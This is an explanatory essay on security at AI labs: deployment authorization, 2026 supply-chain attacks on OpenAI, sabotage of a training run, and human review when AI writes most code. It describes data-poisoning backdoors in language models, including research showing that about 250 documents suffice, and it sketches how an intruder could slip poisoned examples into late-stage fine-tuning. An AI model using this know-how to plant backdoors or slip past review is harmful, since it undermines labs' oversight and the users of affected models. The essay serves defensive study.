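Each program on Borg runs under a service identity, which determines what data it can reach. Google's sign-in program, for instance, would have an identity that can reach account records. The owners of each service write a policy for what may run under its identity, and changing that policy is a code change that needs review. When someone submits a program to Borg, Borg checks with BAB before issuing the credentials the program needs to prove its identity to other services.

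By default, BAB requires that Google's build system made the program from code in a specified part of the repository, and that the program's settings were reviewed in the same way as code. The build system runs in a locked-down environment that employees cannot access, and it signs the provenance for each program. If a program does not meet these requirements, Borg refuses to start it, even for someone otherwise authorised to run it. BAB also rechecks running programs at least once a day.

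Google designed BAB for insider risk, which it defines to include outsiders who use an employee's stolen credentials. An Aurora-style intruder with a Gaia developer's identity could not have started his own version of Gaia in a data centre protected by BAB without first getting his change through review. BAB would not have hindered the theft of Gaia's source code, since copying code does not involve deploying anything.

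In an emergency, Google lets an engineer run unreviewed code if she gives a reason. Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) logs the details and notifies the central security team and the service's owners, so an intruder who used this route would alert the people most likely to stop him. Services that do not handle sensitive data can have looser policies.

Google makes an exception that is important for AI labs. It writes that human review before deployment does not suit the iterative development of machine learning code, and that it uses "alternative controls" there, which it does not describe. If a researcher tries 50 variations of a training script in a week and a colleague spends 15 minutes on each, reviewing them takes twelve and a half hours. A lab could let small experiments run unreviewed on a separate part of the cluster and require reviewed code only for runs whose results will reach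 customers or feed into the next model. An intruder could still spoil an experiment, but would need a second person to approve any change to a product.

### Packages from outside the lab

Two-person review normally covers code that a company's own engineers write, but most programs also contain third-party packages, which developers download from public collections such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Google checks that an imported change is appropriate but acknowledges that it often lacks the same review controls over outside developers' work.

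Two incidents in 2026 reached OpenAI this way. At the end of March, attackers compromised Axios, a JavaScript package. SecurityWeek reported that this affected a certificate and other material that OpenAI used to sign its macOS applications. Signing lets a customer's computer confirm that a program came from OpenAI, so an attacker with the certificate might have been able to pass off their own software as OpenAI's.

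On 11 May, attackers compromised packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building web applications. Two OpenAI employees' devices downloaded a malicious version. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack*, the attackers gained limited access to internal source code repositories and took a small amount of credential material, but did not alter any repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* reports that the company checked its published software, found no unauthorised changes, and decided to revoke its old signing certificate on 12 June.

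Unlike the Aurora attackers, these attackers did not have to persuade an employee to click a link, but the result was similar because they gained the access of two employees whose machines could reach the code. The account of the outcome comes from OpenAI, and no outside review of it has been reported.

An AI company can also be the compromised supplier. CyberInsider's *OpenAI confirms exposure in recent Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* reports that the same campaign involved hundreds of malicious packages connected to compromised projects, including some from the French company Mistral AI. Developers who trusted a package because of Mistral's name would have had little reason to inspect it.

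After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun introducing a setting that makes its package software refuse very new releases. Operators of public collections often find and remove malicious packages within days, so waiting gives others time to notice the problem. OpenAI was installing the new protections in phases and had not yet reached the two devices. The setting also blocks urgent security fixes when they are first released, so a lab needs a way to let them through.

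Provenance offers limited protection here. The malware could reportedly produce valid SLSA Level 3 attestations, or signed provenance records, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages*. A valid record shows which build process made a package, but not whether only the rightful owners were using that process. The SLSA project is working on a Dependency Track, which would grade how companies bring in outside code, and a Build Environment Track for detecting tampering with the machines that run builds.

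### Why a model is harder to check than a program

Engineers can check a program against its source code because each part of the program comes from particular lines. A model's weights come from its training data as a whole, so no line of source code corresponds to a given weight. Anyone who compared two versions of Juniper's software could see the replaced constants. But one more day of training slightly changes nearly all of a model's billions of weights, so engineers cannot distinguish a planted change from ordinary learning by comparing the files before and after.

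Training the model again is not a practical check either. A large run can cost tens of millions of dollars, and two runs on the same data seldom give identical weights. One reason is that computers round after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thousands of chips working in parallel do not always finish in the same order, and the small differences build up during training. A lab can make training repeatable with enough effort, though this usually slows it down, and the lab would still have to pay for the second run.

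A back door in a model is a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Testers of the finished model are as unlikely to come across it as they are to guess a secret password built into a sign-in program.

### Planting a back door with 250 documents

An outsider might be able to alter a model without access to the lab. Models learn from huge amounts of public text, so anyone who publishes a web page may contribute to the training data. Deliberately adding harmful examples to that data is called data poisoning. Researchers had generally assumed that a poisoner would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to attack.

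*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on amounts of text proportional to their size, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the proportional amount of text, which brought the number of combinations to 24. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

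The poisoned documents were meant to make the models write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish afterwards. The test compared the perplexity of the models' text, a measure of how improbable it is, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough to create the back door.

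The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to how well the poisoning worked. The 250 poisoned documents in the largest model's training data amounted to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total.

A lab could not find so little text by reading the dataset, because 260 billion tokens would take 13 million hours to read at 250 words a minute and three words for every four tokens. Sampling would not help much. If the average document is 1,000 tokens long, the dataset contains 260 million documents, and a random sample of 100,000 has only about a 9% chance of including any of the 250. An automatic filter could easily remove the gibberish used in the experiment, but an attacker who wanted subtler behaviour would presumably write documents that looked ordinary.

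Anthropic describes the gibberish in the experiment as a low-stakes behaviour and writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Earlier work had found such harmful behaviour harder to plant. The largest model in the experiment is also small compared with the leading commercial models of 2026.

Souly and colleagues state that they did not test whether the back door would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites their experiment as evidence that planted behaviour does survive it. In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues planted a back door that made a model switch from English to German. The back door slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

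The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage in which a developer trains an existing model on a smaller set of examples. This back door made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the total, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

An Aurora-style intruder would have an advantage in fine-tuning over someone who publishes poisoned web pages. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* notes that poisoning the later stages requires access to part of the training pipeline, which people on the open web do not have. An engineer on the training team may well have that access. An intruder who had compromised the engineer's laptop could add a few hundred examples to a fine-tuning set, and could choose a set used near the end of training so that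 less clean training would follow to weaken the back door.

Anthropic argues that the defender has one advantage in data poisoning, because the attacker must choose the documents first and the lab can then examine both the data and the trained model. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) instead proposes rewriting the data before training to remove harmful patterns. The lab would not need to know which documents are poisoned, but it would be harder to tell afterwards what an outsider had supplied unless the lab kept the originals.

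### Signing datasets and checkpoints

By signing a dataset, a lab can at least make sure it hasn't been altered since it was checked. The lab calculates a hash for every file, and a protected system signs the list of hashes with a private key that only that system holds. When a training job loads the dataset, it recalculates the hashes and uses the matching public key to confirm that the list is genuine. If any hash differs, the job stops.

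Google Cloud describes a similar procedure for software, in which each pipeline step adds a signed attestation and the deployment check verifies them all. The same method works for model checkpoints. Hashing a one-terabyte model at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes, which is short compared with a training run that lasts weeks.

Signing would stop an Aurora-style intruder from using an engineer's identity to edit a stored dataset or swap a checkpoint for one he had trained elsewhere, but only if the engineer could not sign files herself. Otherwise, he could sign his own version from her laptop. The training system should therefore hold the key and sign a checkpoint only if it came from a run that used reviewed code and signed data. But a signature on a dataset shows only that the files have not changed since the lab signed them, so it would not reveal 250 poisoned documents that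 were already in the collection.

Signed records also help a lab clean up after an alteration. Suppose a lab discovers in October that someone altered a fine-tuning set in March. If the record for each checkpoint lists the data, the code and the earlier checkpoint it came from, the lab can search for every model that derives from the altered set. Without those records, it would have to suspect every model it had trained since March.

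### Sabotage of a training run

The best-known case of deliberate interference with AI training involved an insider. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese technology company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. The company said that its commercial products were unaffected and that reports of the sabotage affecting 8,000 chips and costing tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

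ByteDance did not publish a technical account, so outsiders cannot say which controls would have helped. The case is still useful because it involved neither a back door nor a finished product. A saboteur who only wants to slow a rival's research can make experiments give wrong results. Most experiments in the field fail anyway, so another failure arouses little suspicion, and researchers may abandon a good method because of it.

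An Aurora-style intruder could do the same with a researcher's identity. Signed data and checkpoints would rule out some explanations for a bad result. Rerunning the most important experiments from a clean copy of the code, under a different person's account, would help rule out others. This takes much less compute than repeating a full training run, because the lab only needs to check whether the result is roughly the same.

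### Review when AI writes most of the code

Most of these controls depend on a person reading changes to code, and AI labs now produce far more code than they did a few years ago. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

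An engineer who spent one hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours to keep up at the same reading pace. This estimate relies on Anthropic's own figures, and lines of code are a crude measure of work, but even half of that increase would take up much of the working day.

The best evidence from outside AI labs comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes that a developer asks colleagues to accept) by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI adoption may not have caused all of this increase. The paper's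 more cautious estimate, which allows for changes that affected the whole company, is 1.46 times.

The number of people reviewing grew much more slowly, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Pull requests that received | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

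By the end of the study, the company was merging almost a third of changes without human review, and engineers approved many of the others without comment. Not all of its code still got two-person review, which SLSA's highest source level requires. An intruder with a developer's identity would have had a better chance of getting a change in unseen than a year earlier.

He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign of a rise in follow-up fixes. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, though the researchers warn that both measures are coarse. It is very weak evidence about sabotage, because developers reverse a change when something has stopped working, and a competent back door doesn't break anything.

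Automated review covers part of the gap. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic runs a Claude reviewer on every proposed change to its code. Such a reviewer reads the thousandth change of the day as carefully as the first and may well spot an intruder's work. But it should not count as the second person, because if one model both writes and reviews a change, it may miss the same fault twice, and no human has taken responsibility for the result.

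An engineer whose AI agents write most of her code may mistake an intruder's edit for an agent's work, because she cannot rely on remembering what she wrote. Aurora's victims did not have this problem: a Gaia developer in 2009 might have noticed a line in her own files that she had not written. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore".

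Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source AI projects and found that people now write fewer review comments per line of code, and far fewer on changes from automated accounts. They propose that independent auditors regularly choose a piece of a lab's work and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without AI help. If nobody can, the lab would have to pause any release that depends on that work until somebody understands it.

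The number of audits needed depends on how common the problem is. If the people responsible could not explain a quarter of the lab's work, the chance that 17 randomly chosen audits would all miss the problem is 0.75^17, or less than 1%. If they could not explain 5% of it, the lab would need 90 audits for the same confidence. The proposal is new and includes no report of a trial at a lab.

These audits are much better at finding a general loss of understanding than at finding a single planted change. If a lab completes 1,000 pieces of work in a quarter and auditors pick 17 at random, there is a 1.7% chance that they pick the one containing an intruder's change. Auditors can improve those odds by choosing the riskiest work, such as the programs that start training runs or sign checkpoints.

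A lab could also have people thoroughly review every change that affects its critical programs and leave more of the other changes to automated checks. If 1,000 engineers each submit 44 changes a month and 2% of those affect critical programs, a half-hour review of each would take 440 hours a month, which is less than three people's full-time work. The lab would have to choose the 2% carefully, because the critical programs also rely on shared code and outside packages, where an intruder could put his change.
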